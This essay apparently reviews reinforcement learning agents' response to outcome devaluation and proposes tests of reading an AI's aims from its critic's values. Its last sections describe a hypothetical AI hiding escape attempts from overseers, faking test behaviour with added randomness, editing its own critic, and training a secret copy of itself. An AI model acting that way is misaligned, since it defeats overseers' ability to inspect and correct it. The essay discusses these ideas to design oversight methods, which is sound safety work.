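Wan and colleagues looked for the causes in three simple planners that performed about equally well before the change. Only one adjusted. It used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen situation at each step, so the lower reward at T1 eventually affected values everywhere. Another planner updated only the value of the situation it was in, so values elsewhere did not change while it was confined to the zone around T1.

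The remaining planner also chose situations at random, but its model predicted two steps ahead. Where the agent ends up after two steps depends on its second action, so the model had learned the agent's old habit of heading for T1. The successor representation has the same weakness. Van Seijen and colleagues had found that predicting further ahead made this worse. Regret was about 1,700 steps with a one-step model, 24,900 with a two-step model and 34,800 with a five-step model.

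After the change, the two planners that failed earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. The planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Partly corrected values can therefore produce worse behaviour than entirely outdated ones.

MuZero's difficulty may come from how it stores values. When it plans, it calculates an improved value for its current situation and saves it. It later trains its critic on the saved value instead of calculating a new one. Replaying a journey from before the change therefore trains the critic on the old value again, even if the agent has since learned that T1 gives less reward. Wan and colleagues think this is part of the explanation, but they did not test it by changing MuZero.

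For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the problem was in the models. Both agents train their models on a large memory of past experience, which still contained many visits to T1 from before its reward dropped from 4 to 1. A model trained on equal numbers of old and new visits would predict a reward of about (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Wan and colleagues found that DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1. When they let it train everywhere again for much longer, it still went to the worse target.

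Clearing the memory when the reward changed did not solve the problem. DreamerV2 then predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for everywhere else became wrong, so it no longer predicted that another location offered a better reward. Neural networks often lose earlier knowledge when they train only on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

### Repairs that worked

Wan and colleagues repaired linear Dyna, an older and simpler method that learns a model and uses it to update cached values between actions. Their version made these updates for situations the agent had visited, whereas the original used artificial inputs that did not correspond to any real situation. The repaired method adjusted almost completely in Mountain Car, even when half of the agent's actions had random effects. It needed a large memory, because situations near T1 soon filled a small one and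 the agent stopped updating the rest. The same approach did not work with neural networks, which still had problems with old data or forgetting.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found a way round this problem in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. Once the agent has stored a set number of experiences from one neighbourhood, each new experience there replaces the oldest. The agent judges what is nearby using a separate network, trained during random exploration to recognise situations that are only a step apart. New visits to T1 then replace old ones without removing what the agent knows about T2.

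With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adjusted. In the arm task, DreamerV2 predicted the correct reward of about 1 at the first target. With an ordinary large memory, it predicted about 2.5 there. With a small memory, it predicted 1 but forgot the reward at the other target.

In a small grid task, two agents with large ordinary memories came close to the best possible reward after the change and then got worse. For a time, new experiences near T1 outnumbered the old ones, and the memory still held enough experiences from elsewhere. Then the useful old experiences disappeared too. Whether these agents appeared able to adjust in a single test would therefore have depended on when it was run.

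| Agent | Result after a local change in reward | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Adjusted sooner than Sarsa(λ), but not at once | Trains its critic on values saved before the change |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a large memory | Failed | Old rewards remain in memory |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a cleared memory | Failed | The model forgets other places |
| Original linear Dyna | Failed | Updates values for artificial inputs |
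| Repaired linear Dyna | Adjusted | Updates values for situations it has visited |
| PlaNet, DreamerV2 and deep Dyna with local forgetting | Adjusted | Replaces old data only where new data arrive |

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, and only in tasks that were easy to explore. The arm in their experiments reached a target in about 25 actions on average, and they caution that longer tasks might also require better planning. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the test, with random rewards and changes in where actions lead.

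### The critic's values before and after

Wan and colleagues also charted the values their Mountain Car agents had learned, before and after the reward changed. Two numbers, the cart's position and speed, describe every situation in this task, so one chart can show the value of each situation.

In the repaired version of linear Dyna, the values were close to correct for most situations both before and after the change. In Sarsa(λ), only the values near T1 changed, as the theory of cached values predicts. Experimenters can observe this staleness directly in an artificial agent, but have to infer it in a rat.

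The other two agents show that an agent's choices can be better or worse than its learned values suggest. Original linear Dyna already had poor values before the change, some too high even for T1's full reward, but its choices looked reasonable. In the neural-network version of Dyna, the values still looked right when charted after the change, but the cart did not take the best route.

Small errors could explain how that happens. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in this task, a situation 50 steps from a reward of 2 is worth 1.22, and one 51 steps away is worth 1.21. An error of 0.02 would be almost invisible on a chart but could reverse the agent's choice between them. Wan and colleagues judged these charts by eye and used a very small task, so their results don't show how often a larger agent's behaviour would fail to match its values.

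### Experiments from 2026

Two searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no newer test that changes a reward in one place and measures behaviour elsewhere. Recent experiments with learned models have mostly changed the environment's dynamics rather than its rewards.

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained a simulated walker with DreamerV3, a later version of the same system, and then doubled gravity. Copies of the trained agent continued with the same memory. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, a copy that kept all its old experience scored 256 on average, one that discarded all but the latest 10,000 steps scored 459, and one that kept the experience but replaced the part of its model that predicts movement scored 441.

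When gravity rose by only half, discarding old experience hurt performance. The copy that kept all its experience recovered to a score of about 900, while the one that discarded it reached about 716. Yang used one walking task and three runs per condition for the main comparison, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Discarding nearly all old data worked under doubled gravity because the walker kept practising the whole task and could replace what it lost. An agent confined to the zone around T1 could not do that. Whether discarding old data helps therefore depends on how much of it is still accurate and whether the agent can collect it again.

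A stored reward prediction can also become unreliable when no reward has changed. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes simulated robots whose movement changed after training. One agent had to relearn without real rewards, using the reward predictions in its world model. Its performance improved at first, then became erratic and declined, particularly in the orbital and assembly tasks. The likely cause is that updating the model changed how it represented each situation, while the reward predictions still relied on the old representation. The same problem could make a critic's previously correct values wrong without any devaluation.

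Even an agent with a good updating rule needs evidence before it can update. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026), an agent that could not update its model kept following its usual route through a maze after a gate on that route had closed. An agent that could update changed its route, but only after it came close enough to observe the gate, and it took longer if it started further away.

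*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to reality, but only 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car moved. It leaves changes in reward to future work. *Reward Inflation* (2026) changed the reward by switching a simulated runner's task from running forwards to running backwards. But the runner then practised the new task with the new reward, so the experiment measured relearning and could not show whether old values would have adjusted without practice.

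### What the training method leaves open

The failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 show that an agent with a model may still not respond to devaluation, but an agent trained without one may not behave habitually either. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used an ordinary actor-critic method to train a recurrent neural network, whose activity carries information from one step to the next. They gave it no model of the task. After training on the two-step task, with its connections fixed, the network made choices in the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

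Training slowly adjusted the network's connections over many rounds with varying rewards, until the network could learn through its activity which situation currently gave high rewards. It could then respond to a reward after an unlikely transition as a planner would, although a researcher who knew only the training method might have expected it to rely on cached values.

This was not a devaluation test. The network was trained with rewards that kept changing, so tracking them closely would have earned it more reward. It might respond differently if an outcome that had been rewarding throughout training suddenly became worthless.

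Goal misgeneralisation is a related problem in which an agent remains skilled in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, agents often ran to the end anyway and missed it.

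The coin in that experiment was worth as much as before. If the critic gave a high value to the end of the level, it had therefore learned the wrong thing about what earned the reward, rather than keeping a stale value of the kind that devaluation produces. The agent's route alone also doesn't show what the critic valued, because the actor could run past a coin to which the critic gave a high value. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could compare the critic's values when the agent is beside the coin and when it is at the empty end of the level.

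### A proposed experiment with language models

An early test of a language model gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a text version of the two-step task. Schulz and Scheuber cite the result as evidence that GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. The result is now mainly of historical interest and, like other results from that task, does not show how GPT-3 would respond to devaluation.

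Unlike rats, language models are trained on text that includes descriptions of psychological experiments, so a model may behave as people do in an experiment because it has learned what usually comes next in such a description. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text ruled out this explanation.

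A proposed devaluation experiment starts with identical copies of an agent that learns by trial and error which responses to which cues earn rewards. One copy trains briefly and another at length. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by announcing that it has become worthless or by cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase with no announcement. Finally, they run an extinction test.

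The two ways of devaluing the outcome could affect different parts of a language model. A statement in the conversation can change the model's responses without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Anything the weights store about the outcome's old value would remain and could influence behaviour again in a new conversation. If the silent phase involves further training, it could change the weights.

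Another copy of the agent is given a description of the training history but is not trained. If it keeps responding for the worthless outcome as the trained copy does, a description alone can produce the behaviour, and the experiment has not shown that practice created a habit. If it responds differently, training did something that the description did not. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenters would have to show that the copy can use such a description in another task.

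Schulz and Scheuber designed the experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour. One is that goal-directed control is weak because the agent has a poor record of which response earns which outcome. The other is that a direct path from cue to response has become too strong.

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of what each response earns | Effect of silencing the cue-to-response path |
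|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Keeps responding after brief or long training | Poor | Still keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Keeps responding only after long training | Intact | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Silencing the cue-to-response path is the most informative part of the test because it changes the agent's network but not the text it receives, so a difference in behaviour could not come from what the agent had read. But this works only if the experimenters can separate that path from the rest of the network, and training may not keep the two separate.

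Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, have built a language-model agent in which the parts are separate by design. It gives each possible action a score of

U(a) = w_G Q(a) + w_H H(a)

where Q is how well the action should serve the current goal, H is the strength of the habit, and the weights w_G and w_H add up to 1. Suppose w_G is 0.4, a habitual action has a Q of 0.2 and an H of 0.9, and an alternative has a Q of 0.8 and no habit behind it. The habitual action wins by 0.62 to 0.32. If an experimenter removes the habit term, it loses by 0.08 to 0.32.

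Habits would be easy to silence in this agent, but Bao and colleagues took them from a collection of 571 everyday habits and had a language model assign their strengths, so the agent did not learn them through practice. Silencing them would test the designers' formula, whereas Schulz and Scheuber's experiment requires habits that the agent has acquired through its own rewards.

Their experiment is only a design, so it provides no evidence yet about whether language models form habits. It also would not measure a critic directly. If silencing the path made the agent stop responding, the path might have contained either a cached value or only a tendency to repeat the response, as in the value-free model of habit.

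## What out-of-date values would do to a readout of a brain-like AGI's aims

A devaluation test could also check a method of finding out what a machine wants. The method would suit Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like AGI. An observer would find the activity in the world model that represents some concept, such as "more computing power", feed that activity to the critic and record the value that comes out. If c is the concept and x(c) is the activity that represents it, the readout is

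R(c) = V(x(c))

The observer would repeat this for many concepts and infer that the machine wants the ones with the highest readings.

The main reason to try this is that a machine's behaviour may not reveal its motive. In the discussion of his post *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes points out that a machine may behave well because it wants to, or because it is waiting for a chance to do something else. He compares this to two stories, one about a kind character and one about a villain pretending to be kind, that could be identical until page 72. The critic's values might differ between the two cases from the start.

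Behavioural tests are also hard to interpret because an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may simply be unable to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes that try to decode goal-related information from the agent's internal activity. A probe may find information that the agent never uses, whereas the critic's output in Byrnes's design helps to decide which thoughts persist. An observer could also use the critic's values as a warning about a plan that nobody yet understands.

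In the same post, Byrnes considers writing values into the critic as well as reading them. Programmers would find the machine's concept of human flourishing and give it a very high value. He calls this plan mediocre and does not know whether it would lead to a good future. Reading and writing both require finding the activity pattern that represents the concept, and a pattern that appears when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent only the words. Out-of-date values would be a problem even if the observer had found the right concept.

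### Four ways to misread the critic

An action can keep its learned value after its purpose has gone. Byrnes used to take out his phone because he was thinking of checking Twitter. Eventually, taking out the phone became attractive in itself, and he did it without knowing why. Something similar could happen to a brain-like AGI that has spent a year applying for computing time to run climate simulations. If its employer cancelled the simulations, its critic would still give "obtain more computing time" a high value until an application turned out worse than the critic predicted. An observer who read the critic's values before then would conclude that the AGI wants computing power.

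This error would affect some of the concepts that safety researchers worry about most. Money, access and computing power serve so many purposes that a machine would often practise obtaining them. A high value for any of these could be left over from an old task, or it could reflect a harmless current purpose or a real desire to accumulate.

Langosco and colleagues produced similar behaviour in a maze game that rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This behaviour shows what the actor had learned to pursue, but not how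 highly the critic valued a spare key.

A new bodily state can make the readout too low instead of too high. Suppose a machine controls a robot and has a built-in drive to keep its motors cool. The motors have never overheated, so the critic gives "go to the cooling bay" a value near zero. When they first overheat, the value may stay near zero until the robot has visited the bay. Similarly, thirsty rats had to taste strong sugar solution before they favoured the lever that earned it. An observer would conclude that the machine doesn't care about the bay, but one visit could make that conclusion wrong.

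Byrnes uses himself as an example. He knows that cocaine would cause intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, because reading about a drug does little to train the critic. Someone who read his values today would learn little about what he would want after trying it.

The readout also depends on which signal the observer uses. If Byrnes is right about the salt experiment, the innate circuitry can give a thought a positive valence before the critic has learned anything new. An observer who reads that final valence would see a change that doesn't appear in the critic's output, but only for the machine's state at that moment.

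A value-free habit would mislead an observer differently. Suppose a machine has archived its records every evening for years, and the evening routine now triggers archiving through repetition alone. The critic gives archiving a value of about zero. An observer relying on the readout would expect the machine to stop, and might suspect a hidden aim when it continued. As Bao and colleagues note, behaviour alone would not show why the machine continued.

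Byrnes's account mostly rules out value-free habits. He thinks people perform a voluntary action only when the thought of it has positive valence, so a habit should appear in the readout as a thought with a high value. But he also thinks the brain contains smaller learning systems with their own rewards, for instance for the details of movement. Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal that suggests repetition can also strengthen actions. Whether a brain-like AGI had value-free habits would depend on which of these mechanisms its designers copied.

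Even in simpler agents, the actor's behavior can fail to match the critic's values. In a game that rewarded agents for getting a coin, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let agents pass through the wall at the end. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training, but the agents kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times they reached it. Someone using the critic's values to predict the agents' next move there would have been wrong, even though no reward had changed.

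More varied training reduces this problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. In theory, this prevents agents from learning the wrong goal in this way, whereas approximately maximising expected reward does not. Existing regret-based methods were also more robust in grid worlds, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. Such training could give the critic better values initially, but it would not update a correct value that later went out of date.

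Context causes the last of the four errors. Byrnes argues that values belong to thoughts rather than to objects or activities. Someone may like the thought of going to the gym to keep a New Year's resolution and dislike the thought of going to a cold, smelly gym. Similarly, a hospital machine's thought "disconnect the backup server" might have a value of 0.6 during routine maintenance and −0.7 during a power cut (invented numbers). An observer who applied the first value to the second situation would be badly wrong, although both values were up to date.

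Asking the machine to imagine the power cut might not help. Byrnes thinks the world model also learns to predict feelings, so an imagined value can differ from the real one. A person who says "I would be furious" may be only slightly annoyed while saying it. The observer would need to know whether a signal was the machine's response to the thought or part of what it was imagining.

### Predicting the next act and identifying the aim

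One could argue that the critic's values are what the machine wants, whether or not they are up to date. Byrnes's account partly supports this, because the machine chooses plans by their current scores, and a score does not change just because the world model predicts a different reward. If applying for computing time scores 0.8 and everything else scores 0.3, the machine will probably apply. An observer who only wants to block the next application doesn't need to know where the 0.8 came from.

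Two machines can have the same score and both apply for computing time, but for different reasons, so a readout can predict their next act without distinguishing their aims. Suppose one still applies because it used to need the time for simulations that have since been cancelled, while the other wants to train a secret copy of itself. If the committee rejects both applications, the first machine's score should fall until that machine turns to something else, while the second machine should look for computing time elsewhere.

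An aim here is an outcome that the machine would pursue by a new route if the usual one failed. If the outcome became worthless, the machine would give up the actions that served only to reach it. This is close to the definition of a goal-directed action, and a single reading of the critic does not test for either property. A prediction of the machine's behavior may be enough for someone guarding it for the next minute, but someone deciding whether to let it run a laboratory for ten years needs to know its aim.

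A better reply is that the observer should read whole plans. Byrnes suggests, as a simple model, that a thought's value is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts:

V(thought) = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of part i and the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, depend on what the machine is attending to. Consider a factory machine that makes copper parts by one routine and zinc parts by another. In this invented example, each routine has a value of 0.80 and each kind of part has a value of 0.90. With equal weights, both plans are worth 0.85. Copper parts then become a nuisance, and their value falls to −0.60. The copper plan is now worth (0.80 − 0.60)/2 = 0.10, so the machine chooses zinc. Yet "run the copper routine", read alone, still has a value of 0.80.

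Reading whole plans would prevent that false alarm if the machine thinks about the consequences when it decides. Byrnes describes walking to a shelf for candy so often that he eventually sets off without thinking of the candy. If the machine gives a weight of 0.9 to the routine and 0.1 to the parts, the copper plan is worth 0.66 and the zinc plan 0.81. If the zinc routine were worth slightly less, at 0.60, the zinc plan would be worth 0.63 and the machine would make copper parts that it does not want. The observer therefore has to know which thoughts the machine has, as well as what each is worth.

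An intelligent machine might also correct its own out-of-date values. Byrnes expects such machines to have some inconsistent preferences and to resolve the inconsistencies they notice. This would help with values the machine examines, but the machine might resolve an inconsistency in either direction. If it noticed that it liked the copper routine but disliked copper parts, it could give up the routine or decide that it enjoyed the routine for its own sake.

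### Means and ends in the same currency

That possibility exists because, in Byrnes's view, brains have no built-in division between instrumental preferences (for things that serve as means) and final preferences (for things wanted for themselves). The brain treats a high-value thought the same way whatever the reason for its value. A person can still do something purely as a means. When Byrnes first took out his phone to check Twitter, the value came from the Twitter part of the thought. Once the phone had acquired a value of its own, nothing about that value showed that it was derived from Twitter's.

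An observer who compared values to tell means from ends would confuse the two when a value is out of date. Byrnes expects a means to have a lower value than the end it serves, as in the lever task. But devaluation reverses the order, because the food loses its value before pressing does, so the observer would take pressing for the end.

The order can also mislead when every value is current. Suppose an action produces two outcomes in the next step, each worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action is worth 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8, more than either outcome. Money could outrank each thing it buys for the same reason.

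If Byrnes is right, the observer has to change an outcome's worth and see which other values change in response. Even then, a value that stays the same may not be out of date. Byrnes accepts that a machine reflecting on its life might choose to pursue something that began as a means, at the expense of the original end. A readout that listed this former means as an aim would be wrong before the choice and correct after it.

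His evidence for the claim is not strong. It comes mostly from introspection and his model of the brain. He also mentions a survey in which some people called the existence of beautiful things a final goal, even if nobody could ever see them. He finds it revealing that some people would have to stop and think about the question. Their hesitation would fit a brain with no built-in division, but it would also fit a brain with a division that people cannot easily report.

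Suppose he is wrong and the brain records the purpose of each means. If it also uses that record to recalculate the value of a means whenever the purpose changes, the first of the four errors would disappear. The computing-time score would fall as soon as the machine learned that the simulations had been cancelled. The other three errors would remain, because recording a purpose does not give the machine the value of an outcome in a new state, remove a value-free habit or make a value apply in every context.

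If the record has no effect on the values, it would help only the observer. Byrnes imagines designers adding such a record, with a link from an innate drive to "Twitter" and another from "Twitter" to "take out my phone". The links would show how the phone got its value. But they could also go out of date, since a link made last year does not show that the phone still serves that purpose.

Rats' sensitivity to devaluation does not show whether their brains mark the value of pressing as instrumental, because an ordinary world model would be enough to produce that sensitivity either way.

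### A devaluation test of the readout

Experimenters could test a readout before trusting it. A simple test could use the factory machine. All the numbers that follow are invented. An existing agent with a learned model and critic would be enough for a first attempt.

The machine learns to make copper parts by one routine and zinc parts by another. The routines have the same number of steps and get equal practice, and the parts earn the same reward. The experimenters record the critic's value for each routine, each kind of part and each complete plan. They also have the machine choose between the routines 100 times.

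They then make many identical copies. In half of them, they devalue copper parts by handing the machine finished parts while no routine is available and penalizing it for each one it accepts. In the other half, they do the same with zinc. Every copy therefore has the same kind of bad experience, and only the part that causes it differs. Schulz and Scheuber recommend controls of this kind because comparison with an untouched copy would show only that the history changed the machine, not which feature of the history mattered. Some untouched copies would still help measure how much readings and choices vary by chance.

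Separate copies are used for the manipulation check. They choose freely between finished copper and zinc parts, again with no routine available. If copies with devalued copper choose the copper part 5 times in 100, the devaluation worked. If they choose it 45 times, they may still want copper, as many people in the snack experiments apparently still wanted the snack. The experimenters should also make it impossible to store parts, because a machine that expected copper to regain its value would have good reason to keep making copper parts.

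Finally, the remaining copies choose between the routines 100 times. The finished parts drop into a sealed box, so the copies get no reward, penalty or other information about the result. The experimenters read the critic's values before and after these choices. They could also switch off the critic's updates in some copies, and leave others idle before the test to see whether replay changes the values.

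The experimenters should decide in advance what counts as a change. If a machine has no preference, the number of copper choices in 100 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a fall of more than 15 would be unlikely by chance. If readings from untouched copies typically differ by 0.03, a reasonable threshold for a change in the readout would be 0.10. The table gives possible results for copies with devalued copper, assuming they passed the manipulation check and the zinc readings stayed the same.

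| Result | Reading for the copper routine | Copper choices in 100 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout and behaviour both change | 0.80 to 0.12 | 50 to 8 | The readout follows the outcome's current worth |
| Neither changes | 0.80 to 0.79 | 50 to 49 | A stale value is guiding behaviour |
| Only the readout changes | 0.80 to 0.12 | 50 to 48 | Something other than the critic's value is driving the choice |
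| Only behaviour changes | 0.80 to 0.79 | 50 to 9 | The machine is evaluating the whole plan |

When both change, the readout has passed for this routine and this amount of practice. That does not show that it works for a routine the machine has practised a thousand times more. The machine may have worked out the new value while choosing or updated it beforehand through replay, and an observer who only wants a current reading may not care which.

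When neither the readout nor the machine's choices change after devaluation, the readout predicts behaviour very well but is a poor guide to the machine's aim. It correctly implies that the machine will choose copper about half the time, even though the manipulation check shows that the machine no longer wants copper parts. A researcher who validated readouts only by how well they predicted behaviour would count this as a success. The same choices could also come from a value-free habit, in which case the stale value would have no effect on them. To test this, the experimenters could set the critic's value for the copper routine to zero in another set of copies. If those copies kept choosing copper, the value was not causing the choice.

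If the readout changes but the choice doesn't, this suggests that the critic has updated and the actor has not, or that repetition is driving the choice. The agents that ran through the wall show that an actor's behavior can conflict with its critic's values. The machine might also be unable to switch to the zinc routine for an unrelated reason, so the experimenters should check that it can perform both routines on request.

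A change in behaviour alone would fit Daw and colleagues' model, in which planning can take over while the old cached value stays in place. The critic's score for the complete plan, "run the copper routine and get copper parts", helps explain the change. If that score has fallen from 0.85 to 0.10, the critic responds correctly when the thought includes the consequence, and the observer had scored too small a part of the plan. If it is still 0.85, some other part of the machine is making the decision, and the observer is reading the wrong signal.

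The experimenters should repeat the test with an outcome that becomes more valuable, because a readout that is slow to rise could miss a new aim. If that aim were dangerous, missing it would be worse than the false alarms about old aims that come from a readout that is slow to fall.

### What the test would cost

Testing twenty concepts in both directions, with 30 copies per direction, would take 20 × 2 × 30 = 1,200 runs, not counting manipulation checks or untouched copies. A brain-like AGI's world model might contain millions of concepts. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes doubts that people could examine that many one by one. The results would also go out of date as the AGI learned, and developers who kept pausing it to repeat the test might fall behind a less careful competitor.

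Testing a sample of concepts would take less work, but the sample would have to represent the concepts that matter. Experimenters can make copper parts worthless to a machine without much trouble, but they cannot safely or easily do the same with power or human welfare. A good result with factory parts would be some evidence that the critic can keep its values up to date in general, but the critic might have had far more practice with those larger concepts, and they might serve many more purposes.

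### Whether the machine could recognise the test

A test with two equally good products, a sudden penalty for one of them and a sealed box would look like an experiment to anyone who had read about outcome devaluation. A machine trained on human text might therefore choose zinc only because it had read that rats and people switch. The same doubt applies to experiments with language models.

Schulz and Scheuber propose estimating this risk by describing the procedure to language models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three such models predicted the direction and size of both changes. If outside models can predict the factory machine's choices just as well, those choices might come from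 what it has read. A correct prediction would not prove this, since a machine that really had stopped wanting copper would behave the same way.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable AI would plan around the possibility of programmers editing it or shutting it down, as it would any other obstacle. In the comments on his earlier post, he compares it to someone locked in a neighbour's basement, who would try to escape but hide the attempt whenever the neighbour was watching. An AI trying to keep a particular aim could likewise choose whatever it expected to reassure the experimenters.

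Neuropsychologists face a milder version of this problem when a patient may be faking memory loss. They can use a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Guessing gives a score of about half, so a score far below that suggests the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Choices that are too regular could also give a machine away. If it chose copper exactly 50 times in each of twenty sets of 100, its choices would vary far less than chance would produce. But a capable machine could add the right amount of randomness.

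The critic's values would be harder for the machine to fake than its choices. Experimenters could save a copy of the critic and feed it recorded activity while the rest of the machine was switched off and unable to respond. But the machine could still have influenced the critic earlier. Byrnes notes that people cannot cry at will but can sometimes bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, and that an AGI might be able to edit its own critic directly. If such a machine expected someone to read its values, saving the critic just before the test would be too late to prevent this influence.

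Experimenters could make the test less obvious by using changes that happen anyway, such as cancelled orders, finished projects and obsolete products. A machine that does real work would have less reason to treat a cancelled order as a test. If the experimenters had recorded the machine's values beforehand, they could check whether the values of the related routines fell before the machine next performed them. They would lose the matched outcomes and the control over timing, and would still need a separate check that the machine no longer wanted the product.
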